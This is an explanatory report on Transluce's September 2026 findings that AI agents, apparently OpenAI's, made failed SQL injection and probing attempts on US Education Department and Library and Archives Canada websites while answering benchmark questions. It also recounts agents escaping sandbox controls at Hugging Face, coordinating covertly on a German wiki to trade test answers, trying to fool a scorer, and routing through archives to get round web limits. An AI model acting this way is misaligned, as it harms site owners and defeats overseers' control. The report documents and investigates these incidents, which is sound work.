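# Transluce's report of AI agents' failed hacking attempts on Canadian and US government websites, September 2026

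## What was reported, and who is involved?

On September 30, 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack two government websites. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as fetching web pages, to complete a task. One site was the Civil Rights Data Collection, where the US Department of Education publishes statistics about schools. The other belonged to Library and Archives Canada, the federal agency that keeps the country's historical records. The agents seem to have been looking for public information: school statistics on the American site, and divorce records from 1905 to 1911 on the Canadian one. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts as rudimentary and reports no case found so far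 in its data of agents reaching non-public information.

The agents probed the Canadian site on May 28 and June 9 and the American one on June 17. The researchers found traces of these attempts in September, in the public records of two web services that neither government runs. They told both governments in the last week of that month, shortly before they published.

Cable and colleagues "do not confidently attribute" the attempts on the Canadian site to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, though the tactics match earlier activity that they had traced to it. The requests to the Department of Education contain more clues to their origin. Besides these two attempts, agents often behaved badly in ways that fell short of hacking on websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. Some of this behaviour breached the sites' usage policies.

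### Agents, requests and probes

Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a message and stops, an agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, until it has an answer or runs out of allotted effort. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which agencies from four other countries helped issue, distinguishes agents by their ability to reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. A person sets the task but need not approve, or even see, each step. Companies often run many agents at once on the same or similar tasks. Such a group is called an agent swarm, and its members sometimes share information.

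These agents mostly made requests, each a single message sent to a website to get a page or a piece of data. On many sites, the details go in the web address as query parameters, which are named values that specify what to return. The Department of Education's site uses one numeric parameter for the state, another for the year of the survey and a third for what was measured. Changing the state number returns another state's figures. A program can collect a whole table this way without opening the page designed for human visitors.

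Doing this fast and often is a nuisance to the site but not an attack. Library and Archives Canada had already told its users, in *Technical strain affecting our search tools*, that bots sometimes making hundreds of visits a minute appeared to be causing the errors they were seeing.

A probe is a request sent to learn whether a site has a weakness, rather than to obtain an ordinary page. An outside observer can't easily tell why a request was sent. An odd value in place of a state number could be a mistake, a guess at how the site numbers its states, or a test of how the site handles bad input. Cable and colleagues found a series of strange state values in requests to the American site, and they call the purpose of those requests unclear.

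They had less doubt that the next request was an attempt at SQL injection. A site of this kind usually keeps its records in a database that takes commands in a language such as SQL. When a visitor asks for one state's figures, the site's software writes a command to fetch the records for the state named in the request. Carelessly written software pastes whatever the visitor sent into that command. If the visitor sent a fragment of SQL instead of a state, the database may run it as part of the command and, for example, return every record it holds or, in worse cases, change them. The attack and the standard defence are both decades old. A site with that defence passes the visitor's text to the database separately, marked as data, so the database never runs it and the attack fails. Neither government has reported a compromise here, meaning an intrusion in which someone gained unauthorised access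 or control.

The requests that Transluce found on the two sites went through Arquivo.pt, Portugal's public web archive. A web archive keeps dated copies of pages so that people can still read them after the originals change or disappear. Arquivo.pt also saves pages at users' request, fetching each page itself and adding the copy to its public collection. An agent can therefore read a website through the archive, and each reading leaves a public record. The researchers' other source, urlquery.net, is a URL scanner, a security service that visits suspicious links on users' behalf and publishes a report of what it finds.

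A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that developers use to score AI systems. Google's DeepSearchQA is a benchmark for web research. One of its questions is about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four US states, which matches the data the agents were seeking from the Department of Education. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents were being scored on answering a research question, and that nobody had given them a hacking task.

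### Two earlier incidents

By the end of September the public already knew of two cases in which OpenAI's agents had gone far outside their assignments. The more serious one happened in July at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’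 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the models as searching for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them had impossible tasks and hoped to fool it.

The other case became public on September 4, when four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had seen little use for years. The agents were working on web-lookup tasks and found ways to write to the internet, although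 they had apparently been meant only to read it. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) dates the first successful post to May 24 and the start of large-scale coordination to June 16, when agents began trading answers to questions that others would face later. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), and classed it as misalignment, a failure of an AI system to follow human intentions. Researchers believe this swarm was separate from the one at Hugging Face because, as Fortune (2026) explained, the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to break out first.

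Transluce joined the search for further traces. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on September 23, described three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government health-statistics site. The September 30 report follows up on that work. The public heard of the events in a rather different order from the one in which they occurred.

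| Event | When it happened (2026) | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents post on the German wiki | May 24 to June 22 | September 4 |
| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Late September |
| Attempt on the US Department of Education | June 17 | Late September |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |

The attempts on the two government sites therefore came at least three weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, and cannot have resulted from it. They happened during the same weeks as the wiki activity and resemble it, since the agents were looking things up in both cases, but that resemblance alone does not identify the operator.

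### Transluce and its ties to OpenAI

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. It launched in October 2024 and has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities and similar bodies. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) calls it a "research firm", but The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) is closer in calling it a "San Francisco-based lab". Its co-founder and chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is one of the report's two senior authors. He once worked at OpenAI as a research scientist, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

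Only three of the report's eleven authors list Transluce as their affiliation. Two list Corridor, a software-security start-up, two list the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two list AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. One lists the Hertz Foundation, which funds doctoral students in the sciences, and one lists no affiliation.

A skeptic could see a motive to embarrass OpenAI in Transluce's funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of employees of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce examines both companies. All of this money was donated without conditions. The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

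Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman finds that the same people have held roles at multiple member organisations (a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce) and that many of these organisations have financial backing from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. In Bak-Coleman's view, the evaluators are too close to the industry, and to each other, to count as independent.

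When Bak-Coleman wrote this on November 28, some of them had already agreed to work even more closely with AI companies. On September 18, twelve days before the report on the government websites, the Forum published an open letter asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups that would do so at OpenAI.

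Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI will not pay them but will cover the computing costs. Transluce keeps editorial control of its final report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because an internal-only model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text, and Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.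 Transluce has also promised to list any access it requested but did not get.

AI safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. David Krueger of the University of Montreal had told Nolan in September, with METR in mind, that an evaluator whose access depends on a company's discretion has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

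That worry applies to anything Transluce publishes about OpenAI from now on. It applies much less to the September report, which came out six weeks before Transluce announced the pilot and relies on public records that OpenAI could not redact. Cable and colleagues also posted the captured Department of Education requests for download, so readers who distrust Transluce for either reason can examine the requests themselves.

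## What did the agents do on the two websites?

On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's Civil Rights Data Collection, an average of more than two per second over the day. Cable and colleagues report that one of these requests was an SQL injection attempt, and that it came just after about 40 seconds of odd requests.

### The question about school counsellors

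The Civil Rights Data Collection is a survey in which US public schools report data such as how many counsellors they employ and how many of their students have reported bullying over race. The task in Question 250 of Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark is to work out which state out of Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying, according to the survey for the 2017–18 school year. The question names the website to use. Counsellors count as full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

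The answer is the state with the highest ratio of counsellors to reported victims. For example, a state with 4,000 counsellors and 2,000 reported victims would have a ratio of 2. The calculation needs only simple division and eight figures, two for each of the four states.

Getting the eight figures is harder, at least for a program. The agents skipped the menus that human visitors use, so they had to know the number the site uses for each year, measure and state. Cable and colleagues matched the numbers in the agents' requests to the parts of the question.

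| Part of the question | Number in the requests |
|---|---|
| The 2017–18 school year | Survey year 9 |
| Students reported as victims of race-related bullying | Measure 130 |
| Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia | States 11, 28, 41 and 46 |

These numbers would be hard to guess on the first try. The state numbers fit an alphabetical list of postal abbreviations that includes the District of Columbia, which puts Georgia (GA) eleventh and North Carolina (NC) twenty-eighth. A program that sorted the states by full name would get North Carolina wrong. One that used the federal government's standard state codes would get all four wrong, and the error might not be obvious, because the site could return another state's figures.

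So the agents experimented. To find the number for 2017–18, they often tried the survey years in order. There is nothing sinister about that. An agent that knew none of the numbers and counted up from 1 in each list would reach everything in the table within 185 requests (9 for the year, 130 for the measure and 46 for the states). The actual total was about a thousand times larger. Perhaps many agents each worked out the same codes from scratch, or perhaps some collected far more of the survey than the question required. We can't tell which from the total alone.

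The four state numbers alone are weak evidence of a match with the benchmark, since an agent that tried every state would also use those four. Their combination with that year and that measure is much stronger evidence. However, answering the question also requires a figure for counsellors, and Cable and colleagues list no code for one. They claim only that the data on the site "appears to match" the question, which seems about right.

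Cable and colleagues also cite a statistic as a sign that the senders were trying to answer question 250, but it is weak evidence. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag relevant to whose agents these were, and 99.6% of those requests used a combination of the three parameters for year, measure and state. The tagged request they give as an example is for survey year 10, measure 1 and state 1, none of which appears in the table above. The 99.6% therefore seems to cover requests that used the three parameters with any values, and an agent looking up almost any statewide figure would have used all three.

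### What DeepSearchQA tests

Google wrote the benchmark, but the match does not implicate Google, because the questions are public and anyone can run them on any model. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports results for models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google.

The benchmark has 900 questions in 17 fields. Expert annotators compiled them, and three reviewers then tried to answer them independently. Gupta and colleagues thought that earlier tests relied too heavily on questions with a single answer, where an agent can stop at the first good result. Many of their questions require a complete list, such as every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. An agent has to gather data from scattered sources, recognise when two names refer to the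 same thing, and judge when it has searched long enough. The steps depend on one another, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

The sample questions in the paper often require official statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US road-safety agency, Statistics Canada, Britain's Office for National Statistics and the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat. Gupta and colleagues wanted answers that would not change from month to month, so they tied each question to a date or a fixed source. Because governments publish many dated tables, agents working through the benchmark would repeatedly land on government websites even if nobody had picked governments as a target.

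For questions with a list as the answer, the main score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the agent found. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the score is

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that lists all four correct items plus one wrong one has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 0.89. The counsellor question has only one right answer, so an agent scores 1 for naming the right state and 0 for naming the wrong state or two states. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the agent's answer means the same as the official one.

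The score depends only on the agent's answer, so an agent that attempted an SQL injection would get the same score as one that reached the same answer without attempting it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only the answer is a limitation, because they can't tell sound research from a lucky guess. They suggest that future versions could also record an agent's searches and the pages it visited to diagnose failures, without changing how agents are scored.

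The questions were hard for the systems of the time. In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent got 66% of them entirely right and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 65%. Allowing Google's agent eight attempts at each question instead of one raised its share from 67% to 86%, so it would be normal for a tester to run several agents on the counsellor question at once. But eight attempts at 185 requests each comes to fewer than 1,500 requests, far below 200,000.

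One failure in the paper involved another US government dataset, in a question about on-time arrivals at American airports. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly contained all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, kept searching elsewhere, and got the question partly right. The agents on the Department of Education's site also carried on.

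### Forty seconds on June 17

Agents had been sending requests to the site for at least three hours when, at 11:25:23 by Arquivo.pt's clock, one of them requested the figures for state number zero, which does not exist. Eight more strange requests followed in the next 35 seconds, before the SQL injection attempt.

Cable and colleagues could not establish the purpose of the nine earlier requests without the agents' reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts), which only the operator would have. But each of the nine could be ordinary trial and error by a program trying to retrieve figures for several states, or all of them, in a single reply.

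| Time | What the agent put in the state field | An innocent reason to try it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:25:23 | Zero | On some sites zero means "all", or the national total |
| 11:25:25 | A negative number | Some software uses −1 to mean "all" |
| 11:25:27 | 99 | Some datasets keep a high number for totals |
| 11:25:28 | 999 | The same, with a longer code |
| 11:25:30 | Two state numbers and a comma | To get two states at once |
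| 11:25:32 | Nothing | A blank filter often means no filter |
| 11:25:53 | The whole field twice, with different numbers | A common way to ask for two states |
| 11:25:56 | The field twice, marked as a list | The notation that some software expects |
| 11:25:58 | Two state numbers and an encoded comma | In case the site had misread the plain comma |
| 11:26:00 | An SQL injection | None |

A security tester might well begin the same way, because zeros, negative numbers, absurdly large numbers and blanks are standard ways to find out whether a site checks what visitors send it. Cable and colleagues suggest that the first request with a comma may have been such a test. The inputs fit both readings, and the same agent could have had both purposes.

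The SQL injection added an always-true condition to the state number, which on a vulnerable site would have returned the figures for every state. Several of the earlier requests would have returned much the same data if the site had offered an option to request every state. The agent may therefore have been trying to get the whole table from the start and changed only its method. The change still matters a great deal, because leaving a field blank relies on what the site's designers chose to allow, whereas an SQL injection works only if they made a mistake.

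The timing of the requests makes it harder to conclude that the agent grew frustrated and turned to hacking. The first six requests came within nine seconds of one another. After a gap of 21 seconds, the last four, including the injection, arrived two or three seconds apart. This pattern would fit a model that wrote one batch of variations, read the replies, and wrote another. If so, the injection may have been the last item on a list that the agent wrote before seeing how the site handled the three items above it. This is a guess, because the recorded times are when the archive made its copies.

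A single agent may have sent all ten requests, but this is also a guess. They look like the work of one agent because they all use survey year 9, which is correct for the benchmark question, and measure 1 instead of the bullying measure. The sender seems to have entered any valid measure while experimenting with the state field. But other agents were using the site that day, and at the day's average rate, about 85 requests would have arrived during those 37 seconds.

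The injection failed. "Rudimentary" is a fair description, because textbooks use this sort of example to introduce injection attacks. A field for a state number is also among the easiest to protect, since the site can reject anything that isn't a whole number.

### Library and Archives Canada

On May 28 and June 9, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the collection search, the public tool for searching the holdings of Library and Archives Canada. A federal archive is a place to look for divorces from 1905 to 1911 because in several provinces at that time only Parliament could grant a divorce, by passing an act for each couple.

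The 899 requests were very little traffic. In a notice covering the same search tool, Library and Archives Canada complained of bots making hundreds of visits a minute. At that pace, 899 requests would take less than ten minutes. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only requests that went through the Portuguese archive.

Thirteen of the 899 queries, or 1.4%, carried what Cable and colleagues call attack payloads, meaning input designed to find or exploit a weakness. The other 886 were ordinary. The Canadian Press conflated the two figures when it wrote that the attempted hacks "involved 899 search queries". The Canadian episode involved far fewer requests than the one at the Department of Education, where Cable and colleagues report a single injection among more than 200,000, but a far larger share of them was hostile. It took place on two days almost two weeks apart.

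Some of the payloads were SQL injection probes, others tested how the site handled unexpected input, and the rest tried output formats and debugging options, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), which relies on the technology site BleepingComputer's coverage of Transluce's findings. The odd state numbers in the American case may also have tested how the site handled unexpected input.

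Some of these requests are easier to excuse than others. A site that shows a record as a web page can often supply it as raw data too, which is usually easier for a program to use. An agent looking for seven years of divorce records had a plain reason to ask for another format, whether or not the site advertised one. Debugging options are harder to excuse. Developers use them to make a site display its own workings, such as the details of an error or the command it sent to the database, and should switch them off before the site opens to the public. An agent might have tried them only to learn why its search had found nothing, but an attacker could use the same details to work out how the site was built and what to try next. The SQL injection probes have no such excuse, and a stricter count that dropped the milder requests would still include them.

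Bot Mutiny reports that the site returned empty record pages, its usual page for an item in the collection but with no item on it. The simplest explanation is that the site had the standard defence against injection, so it searched for the agents' text instead of running it as a command, and found nothing.

Cable and colleagues nevertheless write that these attempts "apparently" failed. The caution is sensible because some SQL injections affect the database without changing what a visitor sees, and a web archive keeps only what a visitor would see. Someone would have to check the Canadian government's server records for those two days to rule that out.

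## How were the attempts found months later?

The evidence was public from the start. Arquivo.pt saved its copy of the injection attempt on the Department of Education's site on June 17, but there is no sign that any outsider looked for such copies before September. Cable and colleagues told the department about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after it happened.

Transluce started with agents whose behaviour other researchers had already documented, and searched the records of two public web services for requests like the ones those agents had made. It then worked out which websites the requests had gone to and what the agents were trying to do there.

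### What the two services keep

Arquivo.pt, a web archive with files going back to 1996, saves pages on request through its ArchivePageNow tool. The address of each saved copy contains the time of capture, to the second, and the full original address, including any query parameters. A list of copies from the Civil Rights Data Collection therefore shows what somebody requested from the database, in order, and each copy contains the site's response.

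The reports on urlquery.net include the title and an image of the page visited, and the addresses that the service's browser contacted, according to *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a study by the digital-forensics start-up Asymmetric Security. Anyone can search the public reports, which helps security analysts find out whether other people have come across the same malicious page.

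Majid and colleagues think the agents turned to such services because they were restricted in what they could do on the web. The agents could collect the results by reading the same public records that researchers read now, so they could hardly avoid leaving evidence.

The evidence has large gaps, though. Neither service records the agent's instructions, its reasoning, or the company or person who ran it. A saved copy also doesn't show what the agent did with the reply, or whether the agent read it.

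### From the German wiki to the Portuguese archive

Volunteers began searching within hours of the September 4 report on the German wiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd usernames and recurring phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group that soon said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the work had no independent confirmation. In most cases the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell who was running them.

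One of the sites was a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class. Fortune reported that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On some simple text-sharing sites, other researchers found more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

Searching for names and phrases works only where agents wrote something, and a request for a page of statistics contains no prose. In Transluce's report of September 23, Cable and colleagues instead connected requests on urlquery.net to the wiki agents by the information sought, the methods used and the timing.

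This worked well in the Australian case. On June 21, an agent on the German wiki asked for exact prescription figures for local areas in Victoria, Australia. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare publishes these figures, and the urlquery.net records contain attempts to get data from the institute on June 20 and 21. It would be quite a coincidence if an unrelated person had tried to get the institute's figures through a link scanner on the same two days.

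Transluce released a dataset of about 30,000 scans with its September 23 report and invited others to search it. The scans may have come from agents and date from November 2025 to September 2026. Cable and colleagues have more confidence in the records from March 6 onward, when the sender of a series of requests for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as simpler ones failed. The last method reappears in thousands of requests from mid-April. That traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

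Transluce is less sure that agents were responsible for bursts of attempts to get historical theme-park statistics and Thai government data, which urlquery.net recorded in November. The methods were simpler, and a person with a short script could have produced much the same records. If agents were responsible, the behaviour began about six months before the attempts on the two government sites.

The September 30 report added Arquivo.pt as a source, and both failed attempts on government websites were found in its copies. Much of the researchers' remaining work was matching the requests to a likely task and separating the attack payloads from ordinary searches. They released the American captures as a second dataset.

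### How reliable are the copies?

This evidence would have been hard to fake, because Arquivo.pt, not the person who submits an address, sets the date on each copy. Someone who read about the German wiki in September could have sent the archive similar requests, but could not have dated them to May or June without tampering with the archive.

That protection doesn't apply to the newest records. Cable and colleagues report similar activity as late as September 16 and suggest that agents may still have been using these services. By then the wiki story had been public for 12 days. Curious people were examining the same sites and services, and some may have repeated the agents' requests.

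People can also produce similar traffic. Because urlquery.net examines suspicious links, its records presumably include many hostile-looking addresses that people submitted to find out whether they were dangerous. A graduate student who wanted bullying figures for every state might write a script that counts through the state numbers, as the agents did. But the student would have little reason to send the requests through a Portuguese archive, and even less reason to make 200,000 of them in a day.

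The evidence that AI agents made the requests is stronger for the American site than for the Canadian one, because the American requests match a benchmark question. In the Canadian case, Cable and colleagues point out that whoever made the requests used Arquivo.pt, aggressively collected obscure facts and probed for weaknesses, as agents had done before. An agent seems the likelier explanation, because few people would do all three. A person is still possible, since family historians also want old divorce records and some can write scripts.

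The search method favours agents that behave like the known ones, because researchers look for similar requests. If another company's agents behaved differently, or used a service that nobody has thought to search, the researchers would probably have missed them. So we can't use the two datasets to work out how common this behaviour is among AI agents in general. The datasets also leave out any request that an agent sent straight to a website.

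Some scans on urlquery.net are private, and outsiders can't see them. Cable and colleagues say they cannot rule out a successful attack through a private scan or some other route. This caveat matters because Majid and colleagues found agents trying to open accounts with scanning services, and an account might have given them options that anonymous visitors lack. Majid and colleagues do not establish that the agents used such accounts to hide anything.

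The saved replies are good evidence that the attempted injection at the Department of Education failed, though such replies cannot rule out every kind of injection. If the attempt had worked as intended, the reply should have included figures for every state, and the archive would have saved them.

### Asymmetric Security's study

Asymmetric Security took up the search after news of the Australian and American cases. Nine of its staff spent 48 hours searching public data on the last weekend of September, and Majid and colleagues published their full findings on October 1. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the study covers activity against 55 websites between March and September.

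Majid and colleagues examined the archived requests to the Department of Education and agreed with Transluce that they include an attempted SQL injection. They found no proof that it succeeded or returned additional records. Their review is a useful second opinion but adds no new evidence, because they used the same public archive and already knew of Transluce's finding.

Majid and colleagues found that some agents got further on other websites, reaching staging environments, the working copies of a website where developers test changes before releasing them. One staging environment, belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, returned data. As far as the researchers know, all the data that agents got from such systems was already public. On Climate Reanalyzer, a site for climate data, agents looked for files that could have exposed non-public information, but the researchers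 found no sign that they succeeded.

Transluce's most important conclusion is that public information alone cannot rule out that agents reached sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible. This conclusion applies to all the activity Transluce studied, and it gives no particular reason to think that the attempt on the Department of Education secretly worked.

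Smalley's article goes further, saying the agents used tactics "to erase records of the activity". Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric and one of the study's authors, told the *Financial Times* that the agents may have been covering their tracks deliberately. That is possible, but missing records are poor evidence of a motive. For example, the agents used disposable email services, which typically delete messages after a while whatever the user intends.

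Smalley also notes that no outside experts had confirmed the findings and that Asymmetric gave little detail about how it reached them. The second criticism is a little harsh on the October 1 post, which links to many of the individual records. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was investigating and that much of the activity consisted of "routine research tasks" using publicly available information.

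Public records can miss a lot, as events in Australia have shown. On September 23, Cable and colleagues reported that they had seen no evidence that any of the three hacking attempts they had found, including the one on the Australian institute, had succeeded. That same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. According to Smalley, the agents obtained non-public information by breaching Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Medicare and the institute are separate bodies, so Transluce may well have been right about the attempt it saw. But anyone relying only on public records that day would have thought that the agents had obtained nothing private from the Australian government.

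### Had the agencies noticed?

Neither agency has publicly said that it noticed the attempts before Transluce contacted it. A Department of Education spokesperson said afterwards that the department had observed no impact on its services. That could mean that the department saw the traffic in June and dismissed it, or that its staff checked in September and found nothing wrong.

Transluce informed the Canadian government on Monday, September 28. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it was "aware of reports" of suspected agent activity, according to Reuters. This wording suggests that the centre had heard about the activity from someone else, though Library and Archives Canada could still have discovered it earlier. The archive had warned its users about bots, but its notice did not mention hacking or AI agents.

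Both agencies could easily have overlooked the attempts. Because Arquivo.pt fetches pages itself, their server logs would normally show the visitor as a Portuguese web archive, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. The standard defence against SQL injection also works without anyone having to notice the attempt, and public websites receive crude probes all the time. The 200,000 requests in one day should have been easier to spot than the injection among them. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reported on activity that was much more spread out, averaging roughly 180 scans a day over three months.

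The public copies, the agencies' logs and the operator's records would each contain different information, assuming the agencies and the operator kept the usual logs.

| | Public copies | The website's server logs | The operator's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Only those sent through the two services | All requests to that website | All requests by its agents |
| Apparent sender | Not given | Arquivo.pt, for the requests it relayed | The agent |
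| The website's reply | Often saved | Usually only its size and a status code | Whatever the agent received |
| The agent's task and reasoning | Missing | Missing | Available |

An AI agent's operator is in the best position to detect and explain its hacking attempts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave transcripts from its agents to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and supplied a fuller set in mid-August after the investigators pointed out gaps. Transluce had nothing comparable for the government websites.

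The public heard about these attempts from outsiders partly because outsiders publish what they find, while OpenAI had been slower to do so. Smalley reports that OpenAI learned of the Australian breach in mid-August but did not publicise it until the prime minister had. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that OpenAI said earlier in September that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The review could have found lesser incidents that the public did not hear about.

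OpenAI was also contacting the owners of affected websites, and by October 2 it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, up from the dozens it had acknowledged a week earlier, according to Tek Notícias' *OpenAI já alertou mais de 100 organizações para atividades indevidas* (2026). A warning did not necessarily mean a breach had occurred. Transluce was the first to describe the two attempts in detail, but others may have known about them earlier. Neither government has said whether OpenAI had warned it before Transluce did.

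## Whose agents were they?

Transluce has said different things about the two sites, and some press coverage mixed them up. In the part of their report on Library and Archives Canada, Cable and colleagues write that they "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", referring only to the attempts on that site. In the part on the Department of Education, they neither name OpenAI as the operator nor express any doubt about it. They note that more than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" and leave readers to infer that OpenAI was the operator.

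Five days earlier, on September 25, Transluce had said more directly that agents appearing to originate from OpenAI had attempted the hack on the department's site, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). That wording is the article's paraphrase, so Transluce may have put it more carefully. The article quotes Transluce on its other findings, which concerned the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states. Transluce called some of that activity "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

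Of the three accounts, Constantin's *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (2026) is the fairest because it treats the two sites separately. It reports that Transluce could not say for certain that OpenAI was responsible for the Canadian attempts, while the agents on the Education site "seemed to come from OpenAI". Bot Mutiny put the disclaimer about the Canadian attempts right after a paragraph about both sites, as if it covered both. The headline of DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) makes the opposite error by stating OpenAI's apparent involvement as fact.

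### The Canadian attempts

Cable and colleagues list three similarities between the Canadian requests and activity from around the same time that they had already attributed to OpenAI: the use of Arquivo.pt, the aggressive collection of obscure information, and the probing for weaknesses. Each similarity is evidence that OpenAI ran the agents only to the extent that it would be more likely if OpenAI ran them than if someone else did.

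Transluce found the requests among Arquivo.pt's own captures, so they would all have gone through Arquivo.pt, whoever sent them. Reading a Canadian government site through a Portuguese archive is unusual, but that alone doesn't identify the sender. It would be strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's if OpenAI's agents sent most of the requests of this kind that the archive receives, but the public captures can't show whether they do.

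The detour suggests that the agent had limited access to the web. That fits the read-only agents on the German wiki, but other developers restrict their agents too, and any restricted agent has the same reason to look for a detour.

We can infer something about the task from an agent's hunt for obscure facts, but very little about the operator. Web-research benchmarks are full of such facts, because a question that any search engine can answer at once makes a poor test. A shared target would be much better evidence. For example, if an agent on the German wiki had asked about Canadian divorces before 1912, the case for OpenAI as the operator would be strong. Cable and colleagues do not include a shared target among the similarities they list.

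Attack payloads rule out more candidates, since most programs that collect data never send any. But Transluce has not treated them as a sign that an agent is OpenAI's. On May 25 and 26, two days before the first Canadian attempt, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They used SQL injection and path traversal, a way to get files from outside the folders a site publishes. In their September 23 report, Cable and colleagues did not directly link the attempt on the library to OpenAI's agents on the wiki.

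The first Canadian attempt was on May 28, the same day that agents tried to hack Data USA, a site that presents US public statistics. Transluce links the Data USA attempt to the wiki agents. But the shared date is almost no evidence that the wiki agents also made the Canadian attempt, because they were active almost every day. By collusion.wiki's count, they made edits on 26 of the 30 days before they stopped on June 22. An unrelated agent that picked a random day in that period would have had an 87% chance of picking one of those 26 days, and two random days would both be among them about three times in four.

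The fact that the Canadian requests fell in that month at all is stronger evidence, since Transluce's records of possible agent activity run from November to September. But the researchers already knew which weeks had been busy, and may have searched those weeks most closely.

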